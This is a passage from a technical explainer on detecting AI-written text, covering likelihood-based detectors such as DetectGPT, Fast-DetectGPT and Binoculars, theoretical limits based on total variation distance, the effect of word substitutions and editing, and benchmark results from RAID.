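People who do such work unaided are also more likely to be wrongly flagged. The best detector Mady and colleagues built, which combined a newer encoder called DeBERTa with style features, wrongly flagged under 1% of human answers but about 15% of human texts in the other tasks.

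### Changed words and new models

Encoders respond to a changed word differently from zero-shot methods based on likelihood. The simplest such method averages the log probability of every token. Replacing a word that had a probability of 40% with one at 0.1% lowers that token's log probability by about 6. In a 200-token text, this lowers the average by 0.03, and 20 such changes lower it by 0.6. Each substitution may also make the following words harder to predict.

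A word's contribution to an encoder's score is not fixed. Replacing a word with a synonym may leave the text's vector, and therefore the score, almost unchanged, but it can change the score a lot if the network relies heavily on that word. Random substitutions should therefore do less damage to an encoder than to a likelihood score, but their effect is harder to predict.

Hu and colleagues reworded whole texts, but their results still fit this account. After GPT-3.5 changed the word choices, the AUROC of average log probability fell from 0.89 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The AUROC of OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector fell from 0.90 to 0.63.

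The encoder's disadvantage is that it depends on examples of AI writing, which go out of date. Mady and colleagues' best detector, trained on GPT-3.5's output, caught 99.6% of answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash but 82.7% of answers by the later Gemini 3.0 Pro. Both tests used the same threshold and questions from the same dataset.

Broader training can slow this decline. Emi and Spero reported that Pangram caught over 99.6% of texts from each of seven open models missing from its training data, at a 1% false positive rate. But some of those models were related to models in the training data. Vicuna, for example, was trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and Pangram had also trained on ChatGPT's output.

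A detector's performance also depends on which model produced its training text. On LLaMA's text, a RADAR detector trained on Vicuna's output achieved 95% of the AUROC of one trained on LLaMA's output. On Vicuna's text, the detector trained on LLaMA's output achieved only 68% of the AUROC of the one trained on Vicuna's. Vicuna is a chatbot made from the base model LLaMA, so a detector trained on base models may transfer poorly to the chatbots that people use.

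The usual remedy is to collect text from new models, retrain and reset the threshold. A company can do this every few months, but a school that downloads a free detector may get one that nobody has updated. Perrone and Romano tested two published encoder detectors, BERT-Defense and RoBERTa-Defense, on unedited text from four open models. At a 1% FPR, each caught less than 3% of it. This may be partly because the kinds of text were unfamiliar, but neither detector is useful in practice at that rate.

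## Detectors that need no training and read word probabilities

A zero-shot detector runs the suspect text through an existing language model, called the scoring model, to measure how probable each token is. The more probable the tokens are overall, the more machine-like the text. The detector has no training examples that can go out of date, but choosing a sensible threshold still requires some human-written texts.

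The method depends on two regularities: models favour likely tokens more than people do, and different models largely agree on which tokens are likely. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain the first by saying that a model's predictions reflect the combined habits of everyone whose writing it learned from, while a person chooses words to express a particular meaning. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) suspect that models agree because they have nearly the same design and were trained on much of the same web text.

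### Likelihood, perplexity and rank

Let pᵢ be the probability of the i-th token given all the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, the simplest score is the mean log-likelihood:

LL = (1/n) Σ log pᵢ

The logarithms here are natural ones. LL is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more predictable text. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale:

PPL = e^(−LL)

A perplexity of 6 means that the tokens were, on average, about as hard to predict as the roll of a fair die.

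Log-rank uses a token's position in the model's list of predictions instead of its probability. If rᵢ is that position, with 1 for the most likely token, the score is:

LR = (1/n) Σ log rᵢ

A low average log-rank suggests that a machine wrote the text. The logarithm makes the step from rank 1 to rank 10 count as much as the step from 1,000 to 10,000, so a few very unlikely words don't dominate the average.

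*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared these scores on news articles generated by five open models, using each model to score its own articles. The average AUROC was 0.76 for plain rank, 0.83 for log-likelihood and 0.87 for log-rank.

### What one rarer word does

Suppose a model wrote "The old house needed a new roof" and someone replaced "needed" with "necessitated". In the table, each word counts as one token and the probabilities are invented.

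| Token | Probability before | Log probability before | Probability after | Log probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.6 | 0.20 | −1.6 |
| old | 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.05 | −3.0 |
| house | 0.10 | −2.3 | 0.10 | −2.3 |
| needed / necessitated | 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.0001 | −9.2 |
| a | 0.40 | −0.9 | 0.30 | −1.2 |
| new | 0.30 | −1.2 | 0.20 | −1.6 |
| roof | 0.40 | −0.9 | 0.30 | −1.2 |
| Sum | | −12.9 | | −20.1 |

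The mean log-likelihood falls from −1.8 to −2.9, and perplexity rises from about 6 to about 18. The summed log-likelihood falls by 7.2, of which 6.2 comes from the new word and 1.0 from the three words after it.

An unlikely word can lower the score much more than a likely word can raise it. Even a probability of 1 for "needed" would have raised the sum by only 3.0, while the rare synonym lowered it by more than twice that. A model has usually chosen a likely word, so most synonyms will be less likely, and each substitution tends to move the score towards the human side. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) proposes countering this by raising very low token scores to a fixed minimum.

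### DetectGPT: comparing a text with altered copies

A fixed threshold on log-likelihood has a more basic problem, which doesn't depend on editing. Some subjects are more predictable than others, so a person's routine weather report may score as more machine-like than a model's surreal story. DetectGPT deals with this by comparing each text with slightly altered copies of itself:

1. T5, a language model that can fill in blanks, replaces random two-word spans until it has covered 15% of the words. It does this about 100 times, producing a different copy each time.
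2. The scoring model computes the log probability of the original and of every copy.
3. The detector subtracts the copies' average from the original's value.

In symbols, with x for the text and x̃ for an altered copy:

d = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

Mitchell and colleagues also divide d by the standard deviation of the copies' log probabilities, which typically raised the AUROC by about 0.02.

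The reasoning is that a model's text tends to lie near a local peak of the model's own log probability, so almost any rewording lowers it and d is large. People don't choose their words to suit the model, so rewording their text may raise or lower the log probability, and d is closer to zero.

This makes d a measure of curvature. For a function f of one variable, the value at x minus the average of the values a small step h to either side is:

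f(x) − ½[f(x + h) + f(x − h)] ≈ −½h² f″(x)

At a peak, the second derivative f″ is negative, so the difference is positive. Mitchell and colleagues extend this to many dimensions by treating each rewording as a small step in a space of meanings. The replacements have to be plausible, because random words would make almost any text less probable, whoever wrote it. In the team's tests, random replacements worked poorly.

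On the news articles, DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.87 for log-rank. DetectGPT is slow, however, because the scoring model has to process every copy. When Bao and colleagues timed it on articles by five models, it took about 22 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

### Fast-DetectGPT: the same comparison in one pass

Fast-DetectGPT did the same job in 233 seconds, about 340 times faster. At each position, it keeps the original text up to that point and uses a language model's probabilities for the other tokens that could have come next, instead of writing altered copies. The model produces all these probabilities in a single pass through the text.

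Let q be the model that supplies the alternatives and p the scoring model. The expected log probability of the alternatives, added up over all positions, is:

μ = Σᵢ Σᵥ q(v | earlier tokens) log p(v | earlier tokens)

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. If σ is the standard deviation of that total, the score is:

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

The score is high when the actual tokens are more probable than the alternatives. By default, Bao and colleagues' version estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ from 10,000 random samples, but the software can also compute them exactly.

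When p and q are the same model, −μ is the total entropy, which is the model's uncertainty summed over all positions. On text from five open models, entropy alone had an average AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, and log-likelihood alone had 0.87. Fast-DetectGPT, which combines them, reached 0.99. Entropy helps because some words are hard to predict no matter who wrote them. Dozens of nouns could follow "The old", so a low probability there is weak evidence of a human author. In a test on news articles written by ChatGPT, adding the entropy reduced the standard deviation of the token scores from 2.19 to 1.63.

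Bao and colleagues found that human texts scored around 0 and machine texts around 3, but these values aren't universal. *AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that text sampled from the scoring model's full distribution has an expected score of zero. For machine text sampled this way, the detector can only work if human text scores below zero. Sampling that favours likely tokens raises machine scores, so the best threshold depends on settings that a teacher or editor never sees.

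### Binoculars: dividing by the expected surprise

A detector can also mistake a model's text for a human's because it doesn't have the prompt. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are likely to appear together in a response to that request, but without the prompt the combination is very improbable, which suggests a human writer. An odd prompt makes any continuation surprising, whether a person or a model writes it, so the detector needs to estimate how surprising a model's continuation would normally be.

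Binoculars makes this estimate with two related models, a base version and an instruction-tuned version of the open model Falcon. Let p be the tuned model's probabilities and q the base model's. The detector first computes the text's log-perplexity:

log PPL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

It then computes the cross-perplexity, which is the log-perplexity the tuned model would give on average if the base model had chosen each next token:

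log X-PPL = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σᵥ q(v | earlier tokens) log p(v | earlier tokens)

The score is the ratio:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

Unlike most detector scores, B is lower for machine text. An unusual subject raises both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so much of its effect cancels. The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. Its B was 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it as machine-generated. DetectGPT classified it as human-written.

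The ratio works much better than either of its parts alone. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, Falcon's perplexity alone caught 65% of ChatGPT's news articles, cross-perplexity alone caught 4%, and their ratio caught 95%.

Binoculars is closely related to Fast-DetectGPT. If both use the same p and q, μ equals −n times log X-PPL, so Fast-DetectGPT subtracts the same baseline that Binoculars divides by. As this suggests, they often perform alike. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on four kinds of text, the detectors' average AUROCs were 0.957 and 0.955 for GPT-4o and 0.944 each for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

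With either correction, the detector still measures whether a language model would be likely to produce the text. Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on 11 well-known texts by people, and it flagged three as machine-written, including the US Constitution and the "I have a dream" speech. These texts appear so often in training data that language models can predict them closely. It also scored random strings of tokens as strongly human, because no trained model would be likely to write them.

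### Why the baseline doesn't cancel a changed word

The baselines in Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars correct for an odd context but not for an odd word, because the baseline at each position depends only on the words before it. In the house example, the alternatives after "The old house" are the same whether the next word is "needed" or "necessitated".

Suppose the expected log probabilities for the original sentence add up to −20.0. After the substitution, the model is slightly less certain about the last three words, and the sum becomes −20.9. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 5 in both cases and that one model serves as both p and q.

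| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | (−12.9 + 20.0) / 5 = 1.4 | (−20.1 + 20.9) / 5 = 0.2 |
| Binoculars | 12.9 / 20.0 = 0.65 | 20.1 / 20.9 = 0.96 |

The new baseline offsets 0.9 of the 1.0 lost on the last three words, but none of the 6.2 lost on the verb. The Fast-DetectGPT score falls almost to the typical human level, and the Binoculars score crosses the 0.901 threshold from the machine side to the human side.

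DetectGPT has the same weakness for a slightly different reason. If T5 replaces "necessitated" with a more common verb, the altered copy becomes more probable than the original, so the original is no longer near a peak and d falls.

### How length affects the scores

A single changed word has a large effect here because the sentence has only seven tokens. To see what happens in longer texts, suppose that a machine text's tokens exceed their baseline by g on average, and that the log probability at each position has a standard deviation of s. Over n tokens, the top of the Fast-DetectGPT formula is about ng and the bottom about s√n, so:

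d ≈ g√n / s

With g = 0.3 and s = 2, a 100-token text scores 1.5 and a 400-token text scores 3. If human texts score around 0 at both lengths, the longer text is much easier to detect.

The extra length doesn't help if the text is edited at the same rate throughout. If each substitution lowers a token's log probability by 6, as "necessitated" did, changing one token in 20 lowers the average by 0.3 and cancels all of g. Ordinary synonyms lower it less. In a simulation by Mitchell and colleagues, T5 replaced nearly a quarter of the words in AI-written news articles, and DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8. T5 picks words that fit the context, so its replacements probably had much higher probabilities than rare synonyms would.

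In experiments with unedited text, Fast-DetectGPT did steadily better as passages got longer, but DetectGPT did not always improve. Bao and colleagues found that DetectGPT's AUROC on stories by GPT-4 fell once passages were longer than about 90 words. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that T5 fills blanks less reliably when there are many at once, and that filling them in smaller batches might help.

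### The choice of scoring model

The best model for scoring a text is usually the one that wrote it, but a checker rarely knows which model that was. Even when the checker knows, companies often don't release token probabilities for their closed models. In either case, the checker has to substitute an open model and hope that its predictions are similar.

Bao and colleagues measured how much worse detection gets when a different model scores the text. The table compares AUROCs for scoring by the model that wrote the text with AUROCs for scoring by GPT-Neo, an older open model.

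| Detector | Texts | Scored by their own model | Scored by GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | Three kinds of text by five older models | 0.955 | 0.874 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Three kinds of text by five older models | 0.989 | 0.968 |
| DetectGPT | News by Llama 2 | 0.811 | 0.685 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | News by Llama 2 | 0.935 | 0.697 |

GPT-Neo is one of the five older models, which inflates the results in the last column of the first two rows. Text from Llama 2 is a fairer test of a substitute scorer. On that text, with GPT-Neo as the scorer, Fast-DetectGPT lost nearly all its advantage over DetectGPT. Bao and colleagues suspect this happened because GPT-Neo and Llama 2 shared too little training text.

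A bigger scoring model isn't necessarily better. In Mitchell and colleagues' tests with substitutes, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo worked better than the larger GPT-J.

A mismatch can also change which method is best. When GPT-Neo scored text by ChatGPT, plain log-likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.82 for DetectGPT and 0.96 for Fast-DetectGPT, which did best. But plain likelihood did much worse in Zhou and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, averaging 0.73 overall and scoring 0.52 on news, almost the same as guessing.

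Binoculars used a single threshold for every model, but its detection rate still varied. In one test by Hans and colleagues, it caught about 90% of GPT-4's texts. In another, it caught only 42% of 129 texts that they obtained from GPT-4 in March 2024, but 97% of texts from Google's Gemini. Both tests used prompts from the same collection, and Hans and colleagues don't explain the drop for GPT-4.

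The scoring model must also work well in the language of the text. Falcon is weak in languages that are rare on the web, such as Urdu. In these languages, Binoculars rarely flagged human text but often misclassified machine text as human.

### Newer variants of the score

An average discards the order of the token probabilities. *Training-free LLM-generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Lastde, a detector meant to recover some of this information. Lastde treats the log probabilities as a time series, because they tend to jump more abruptly in human text. It compares each short run of values with the next, measures how varied the changes are at several scales, and divides the mean log-likelihood by a number computed from these measurements. The paper reports that this score alone matched Fast-DetectGPT when the scoring model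 had not written the text. A second version, Lastde++, adds Fast-DetectGPT's comparison with sampled alternatives.

AdaDetectGPT changes the log probabilities themselves. Zhou and colleagues explain why with an imaginary language that has only two tokens, "yes" and "no". In their example, people say "yes" 90% of the time and a machine says it 51% of the time. Because the machine gives the two tokens almost equal probabilities, every text of a given length has nearly the same likelihood, whoever wrote it.

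The remedy is to pass each log probability through a function w before subtracting the baseline and dividing by the standard deviation:

d = [Σ w(log pᵢ) − expected value] / standard deviation

In the kingdom, a suitable w can enlarge the tiny difference between the two log probabilities enough for the detector to use it. No w can help if the machine says "yes" exactly half the time, because the log probabilities are then identical. AdaDetectGPT isn't strictly a zero-shot method, because it learns w from sample texts, which takes under a minute.

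Zhou and colleagues report improvements over Fast-DetectGPT of up to 37%, measured as a share of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. The largest gain they report on text scored by the model that wrote it was from 0.897 to 0.935. On GPT-4o, the average rose only from 0.957 to 0.959. The method also has a mathematical guarantee about the share of AI texts it misses, which holds for long texts written by the scoring model. The guarantee doesn't put a fixed limit on false accusations.

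Most of the same researchers took up false accusations in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They keep the form of the Fast-DetectGPT score but replace the log probabilities with the output of a language model that they fine-tuned on human and AI texts. The result is a trained detector. Its new feature is a p-value, which it computes by comparing the suspect text with m human texts of the same kind:

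p-value = (1 + number of human texts with a higher score) / (1 + m)

If 9 of 999 human texts score higher, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 1%. Flagging only texts with a p-value of 1% or less should keep the false positive rate near 1%, if the suspect's writing resembles the comparison texts. Users can choose one of eight fields, such as medicine or news. If they don't, the detector reports the highest of the eight p-values, which makes a flag less likely.

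On new texts from these eight fields, the detector caught 83–99% of AI texts at the 1% setting. It wrongly flagged no more than 1.3% of human texts in seven of the fields and 2.7% in news. On RAID, a public benchmark with different human texts and different models, the same setting wrongly flagged 0.7% of human texts but caught only 45% of GPT-4's texts. The 5% setting caught 78% of them.

AdaDetectGPT did badly on RAID, with an AUROC of 0.688, compared with 0.831 for plain log-likelihood, 0.862 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.954 for the new detector. The function w had apparently adapted to the training texts in a way that hurt detection on other texts, so a little training can make a zero-shot score less reliable on unfamiliar text.

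### Asking a model to rewrite the text

Another kind of detector, RAIDAR, has a language model rewrite the suspect text and measures how much the text changes, instead of using token probabilities. According to *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026), AI text tends to survive rewriting "largely unchanged", while human text is revised much more. The idea resembles DetectGPT's, since a model has less to improve in text that already resembles its own output.

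*Learning to Rewrite* (2024) gives the formula for comparing the original x with the rewritten version x′:

similarity = 1 − Lev(x, x′) / length of the longer text

Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. If a model makes 100 such edits to a 1,000-character text and leaves its length unchanged, the similarity is 0.90, and with 400 edits it falls to 0.60. A simple classifier, such as logistic regression, then learns the threshold from labelled texts, so RAIDAR needs a little training too.

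The checker needs only the rewritten text, so a closed model that doesn't expose its word probabilities can do the rewriting. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) hypothesizes that a model changes its own text even less than it changes another model's, which might help identify the model that wrote a passage.

RAIDAR's main weakness is again the threshold. *Learning to Rewrite* found that the best threshold often differs between kinds of text, so RAIDAR can fail on a kind it hasn't seen. The model also makes fewer changes to text that needs less rewriting, so careful human writing, or a human draft that a model has already polished, may look more machine-generated.

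## What mathematics says about the best possible detector

Real detectors estimate how people and models write from a limited number of examples. An ideal detector would know exactly how likely a person and a model each are to write any given text. Even that detector would make mistakes if people and models sometimes write the same things, and mathematicians can calculate its error rate.

### Total variation distance

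Let H(x) be the probability that a person writes the text x, and M(x) the probability that a model writes it. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any set of texts A:

TV = max |M(A) − H(A)| = ½ Σₓ |M(x) − H(x)|

TV is 0 if people and the model write every text equally often. It is 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose an assignment has only three possible answers, with these invented probabilities:

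| Essay | Probability that a person writes it | Probability that a model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and half their sum is 0.3, so TV = 0.3. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, calls the remaining 0.7 the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller probability in each row. If human and AI essays are equally common, the ideal detector picks the likelier source for each essay, and its error rate is half the overlap, or 35%.

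### The limit on detection

At a given threshold, a detector flags some set of texts A. Its detection rate D is M(A) and its false positive rate F is H(A). The difference between them cannot exceed TV, so:

D ≤ F + TV

This holds for every possible set A, so no improvement in the detector's design can get around it.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, which is the area under the curve of D plotted against F. Since D cannot exceed F + TV or 1, the curve must stay below a line that starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees and reaches the top of the unit square at F = 1 − TV. The corner above that line is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area from 1 gives:

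AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.1, the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. At a 1% FPR, the detection rate is at most 11%.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.755 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The theorem assumes only that human text and AI text each have a probability distribution, and that the detector is given one text drawn from either. But its result is a ceiling, and even the ideal detector may fall well short of it. In the three-essay example, the ceiling on AUROC is 0.755, while the ideal detector reaches 0.695. To keep its FPR at 1%, that detector could flag only one in 20 copies of essay 3, chosen at random. It would then catch 2.5% of AI essays, compared with a ceiling of 31%.

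### Whether the distance is small for real models

The theorem doesn't give the value of TV for any LLM. To argue that detection will get harder, Sadasivan and colleagues assume that as models become more advanced, their text gets closer to human text. They offer two pieces of evidence for this. First, they trained small neural networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and found that the larger networks' output was closer to the original sequences.

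In the second, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with web text. There are far too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced every token with its group. The estimated distance between the models' output and web text fell as the models got larger. Merging tokens can hide differences but cannot create them, so this method estimates a lower limit on the real distance, and that limit can fall even if the real distance stays the same.

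Reinhart and colleagues compared writing styles, and their results are evidence against the assumption. Instruction tuning made models' text easier to recognize, and larger models were no closer to human style.

A detector's results can show that TV is large, because the inequality also means that TV ≥ D − F. In Perrone and Romano's test, Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% of unedited model text at a 1% FPR, so TV was at least about 0.90 for those texts. It caught 31% of human text that a model had rewritten, so TV there was at least 0.30. TV could have been much higher, since a better detector might have caught far more of the same texts. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, likewise argues that a classifier may do poorly because the two kinds of text are close or because the classifier is bad.

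A more technical objection is that an LLM's software picks tokens using a pseudorandom generator, which calculates random-looking numbers from a short starting value called a seed. For a given prompt, the software can therefore produce only as many different texts as there are seeds, and a person would almost never write one of them. This puts TV close to 1, which makes the limit useless. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that, if the generator is good, no detector could exploit this in a reasonable time without knowing the seed. They prove that the AUROC limit still holds for practical detectors, with a negligible correction.

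### More samples from the same source

A checker sometimes has more than one text to go on. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, give the example of a Twitter account with many posts. They show that if TV is above zero for a single sample, the distance for n independent samples taken together grows towards 1. The proof uses a simple counting detector:

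1. By the definition of TV, there is some set of sentences that the model writes more often than people do. Suppose 40% of the model's sentences are in this set and 30% of people's are, so TV = 0.1.
2. The detector counts how many of the n sentences are in the set. It flags the account if the share is above the midpoint, 35%.
3. As n grows, the share settles near 30% for a person and 40% for the model. The probability of each kind of error is at most e^(−n·TV²/2).

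Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the number of samples needed for a given AUROC scales as:

(1/TV²) · log(1/(1 − AUROC))

Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. For TV = 0.1 and a target AUROC of 0.9, their proof gives about 300 samples. This is too low, because the proof assumes the ideal detector always reaches the upper limit on AUROC, and the three-essay example shows that it doesn't. The counting detector alone guarantees an AUROC of 0.9 with about 460 samples, and the number it needs still quadruples when the distance halves. With a slightly higher threshold and about 670 samples, the detector would also guarantee a 90% detection rate at a 1% FPR.

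Those numbers are enough for any human and AI distributions that are 0.1 apart, but some pairs need far fewer. If one in ten of a model's sentences were something no person would write, 22 sentences would include at least one 90% of the time.

The proof requires independent samples, and Chakraborty and colleagues count each sentence as one sample. Sentences in the same essay share a topic, a vocabulary and an argument, so they are not independent. In the extreme case where the first sentence determined all the others, a 40-sentence essay would contain no more evidence than that one sentence. Schnell explains that extra text cannot make the ideal detector worse, but the detector's error rate does not necessarily fall to zero as text is added.

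Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent sentences. They divide the text into independent topics, where topic j has cⱼ sentences and ρⱼ measures how strongly each sentence follows the average of the earlier ones. The number of sentences needed then increases by a term that scales as:

(1/TV) · Σ (cⱼ − 1)ρⱼ

They present this as showing that detection is possible for any TV above zero, but the proof covers only weak dependence. It requires the sum Σ (cⱼ − 1)ρⱼ to be less than n·TV/2, and the sum grows with the text. If TV is 0.1 and every topic has ten sentences, ρ must be below about 0.06. With stronger dependence, the theorem does not guarantee detection at any text length.

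Ordinary phrases also raise the number of sentences needed. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, found that some sentences in AI texts also appeared word for word in human ones. Stock expressions such as "Thank you for your letter" are typical of what both might write. If a share α of a model's sentences follow the human distribution, the main term in the formula becomes:

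(1/((1 − α)²TV²)) · log(1/(1 − AUROC))

If half the sentences are like this, the detector needs four times as many.

Few checkers have hundreds of samples. A social media platform may have that many from one account, but Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a teacher can hardly ask a student to write the same assignment many times. The samples also have to come from one source, but an account's owner may write some posts and generate others. Still, a second text can help a lot. In one test by Chakraborty and colleagues, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two.

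### Many possible human writers

Both sets of results treat human writing as a single known distribution. Garland argues that this doesn't fit a university, where each student writes differently and the marker seldom knows how a particular student writes. Collecting more essays from one student may not solve this, because they reflect that student's habits rather than those of people in general. If a student happened to write exactly like the model, no number of essays would distinguish the two.

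Garland applies D ≤ F + TV to each student separately. Suppose the student who writes most like the model is at a TV distance of 0.05 from it, and the university wants an FPR of at most 1% for every student. The detector can then catch at most 6% of AI essays.

A university might instead limit the average FPR. In Garland's example, 10% of students are within 0.05 of the model and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. The FPR for each of those students is at least 75%, so the average over all students is at least 7.5%, even if the detector never wrongly flags anyone else.

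These figures are illustrative. The real share of such students is unknown, but the same calculation can give an upper limit. If a detector catches 80% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones on average, at most 1.3% of the students tested can be within 0.05 of the model. The share could be larger at a university with different students.

### How much editing makes detection impossible

Li and colleagues, who proposed the minimum token score mentioned earlier, also calculated how much editing it takes to defeat every detector. In their model, each successive token of a text comes from the LLM with probability 1 − ε and from an editor with probability ε. The editor can see the text so far and choose any token. They represent human writing by a set of possible writers, each with their own probabilities for the next token.

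They measure the separation between the LLM and these writers with a number called D₀. For one writer, find the token and context for which the LLM's probability is highest relative to the writer's, and take the logarithm of that ratio. D₀ is the result for the writer with the smallest such value:

D₀ = min over writers of [max over contexts and tokens of log(LLM's probability / writer's probability)]

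There are two cases:

- If D₀ ≤ −log(1 − ε), reliable detection is impossible. Some choice of edits gives the text exactly the same distribution as one of the human writers.
- If D₀ > −log(1 − ε), there is a test for which both error rates fall to zero as the text gets longer.

The share of tokens that the editor must replace is therefore 1 − e^(−D₀). If D₀ is 0.5, replacing about 39% is enough.

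For example, suppose only "however" or "but" can come next. The LLM chooses "however" 80% of the time, and the closest human writer chooses it 40% of the time. The ratio is 2, so D₀ = log 2, or about 0.69, and the editor has to replace half the tokens. Replacing a quarter would leave "however" at 60% or more, still above the human writer's 40%. Replacing half leaves "however" at 40% and "but" at 10%. If every replacement is "but", its share rises to 60%, which matches the human writer exactly.

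A real editor could do this with fewer changes. In Li and colleagues' model, the editor's replacements don't depend on which token the LLM would have chosen, so some of them replace one "but" with another. Someone revising a finished draft could look for "however" and change half of them, which is only 40% of the tokens. Over a whole text, the reduction in changes could be much larger, because D₀ depends on the single most overused token in any context. The 39% is therefore not a safe margin against someone who removes the words the model overuses.

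The theorem relies on several other assumptions:

- The next token depends only on a fixed number of earlier tokens.
- In any context, people and the LLM can produce the same set of tokens. An LLM that samples only from its top k tokens breaks this assumption, because people sometimes use the others.
- Any context can eventually lead to any other.
- The LLM continues from the edited text, whereas people usually edit a draft after the model has finished it.

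The test in the second case also requires knowing the LLM's probabilities, the set of human writers and ε. The theorem doesn't give the length of text the test needs, which could be far longer than an essay. The first case describes the most effective possible editing, so a text with the same share of ordinary edits may still be detectable.

### Limiting the effect of extreme scores

A checker usually lacks the information needed to build that test, but can easily add one part of it, the minimum token score, to an existing detector. Statisticians call this clipping. In the earlier example about the old house, a minimum of −5 would make "necessitated" count as −5 instead of −9.2, so the edit would lower the sentence's total by 3.0 instead of 7.2.

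Clipping also discards real evidence of human writing, because people use rare words too. In Li and colleagues' analysis, clipping increases the guaranteed gap between average human and AI scores when the share of edited tokens is larger than the share of human tokens below the floor.

The test used texts by three open models in three collections, with about 20% of each AI text replaced by randomly placed human passages. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false positive rate, which is more lenient than the usual 1%. LRR divides the average surprise of the tokens by their average log-rank, and "entropy gap" compares the surprise of each token with the model's uncertainty at that point.

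| Detector | Unedited AI text, original score | Unedited AI text, clipped | 20% replaced, original score | 20% replaced, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 62.6% | 59.7% | 9.2% | 16.8% |
| Rank | 70.7% | 65.4% | 0.1% | 21.5% |
| LRR | 71.2% | 67.7% | 22.3% | 48.5% |
| Entropy gap | 91.6% | 87.5% | 61.5% | 84.6% |
| Binoculars | 92.0% | 92.5% | 58.8% | 85.7% |

Clipping restored most of the performance Binoculars had lost, without making it worse on unedited text. It made the other four detectors in the table slightly worse on unedited text. Plain log-likelihood still performed poorly on mixed text, even with clipping.

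The gains were smaller for most detectors on RAID, which includes other kinds of alteration. On paraphrased text, clipping raised LRR's detection rate from 38.8% to 48.1% but left Binoculars at 80.8% and log-likelihood at 27.9%, probably because a paraphraser makes many moderate changes and a floor helps only against extreme scores. These results may be optimistic, because Li and colleagues tuned the floor separately for each kind of alteration, and someone checking a suspect text wouldn't know which kind to expect.

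## Experiments that change the model, the genre or the style

A detector's error rates can change a great deal with a new model, a different genre or an author with unusual writing habits, even if nobody edits the finished text.

### Different models and sampling settings

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *RAID*, to measure how such changes affect detectors. They took about 2,000 human-written documents from each of eight genres: scientific abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia articles. Eleven models then wrote a text to match each document's title.

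Each model generated text once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and once with random sampling from its full distribution. The open models generated two more versions with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely to reappear. This produced about 509,000 machine texts. Altered copies, such as those with misspellings or swapped synonyms, bring the total to over six million.

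Dugan and colleagues tested twelve detectors, four of them commercial, and set each threshold for a 5% FPR. One product, ZeroGPT, had an FPR of at least 16.9% at every threshold. The table gives some of the detection rates on unaltered texts.

| Detector | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | Mistral, base | Mistral, chat | MPT, base | MPT, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RoBERTa (large) | 96% | 34% | 48% | 61% | 53% | 42% |
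| RADAR | 65% | 76% | 54% | 84% | 58% | 77% |
| Binoculars | 69% | 92% | 62% | 92% | 45% | 71% |
| GPTZero | 39% | 97% | 29% | 96% | 25% | 86% |
| OriginalityAI | 99% | 90% | 71% | 96% | 58% | 76% |

OpenAI's detector, which was trained only on GPT-2's output, caught nearly all of GPT-2's texts but only a third of GPT-4's. GPTZero did better on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-2's, which is more useful to a school because few students write with GPT-2. A detector's accuracy on one model is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

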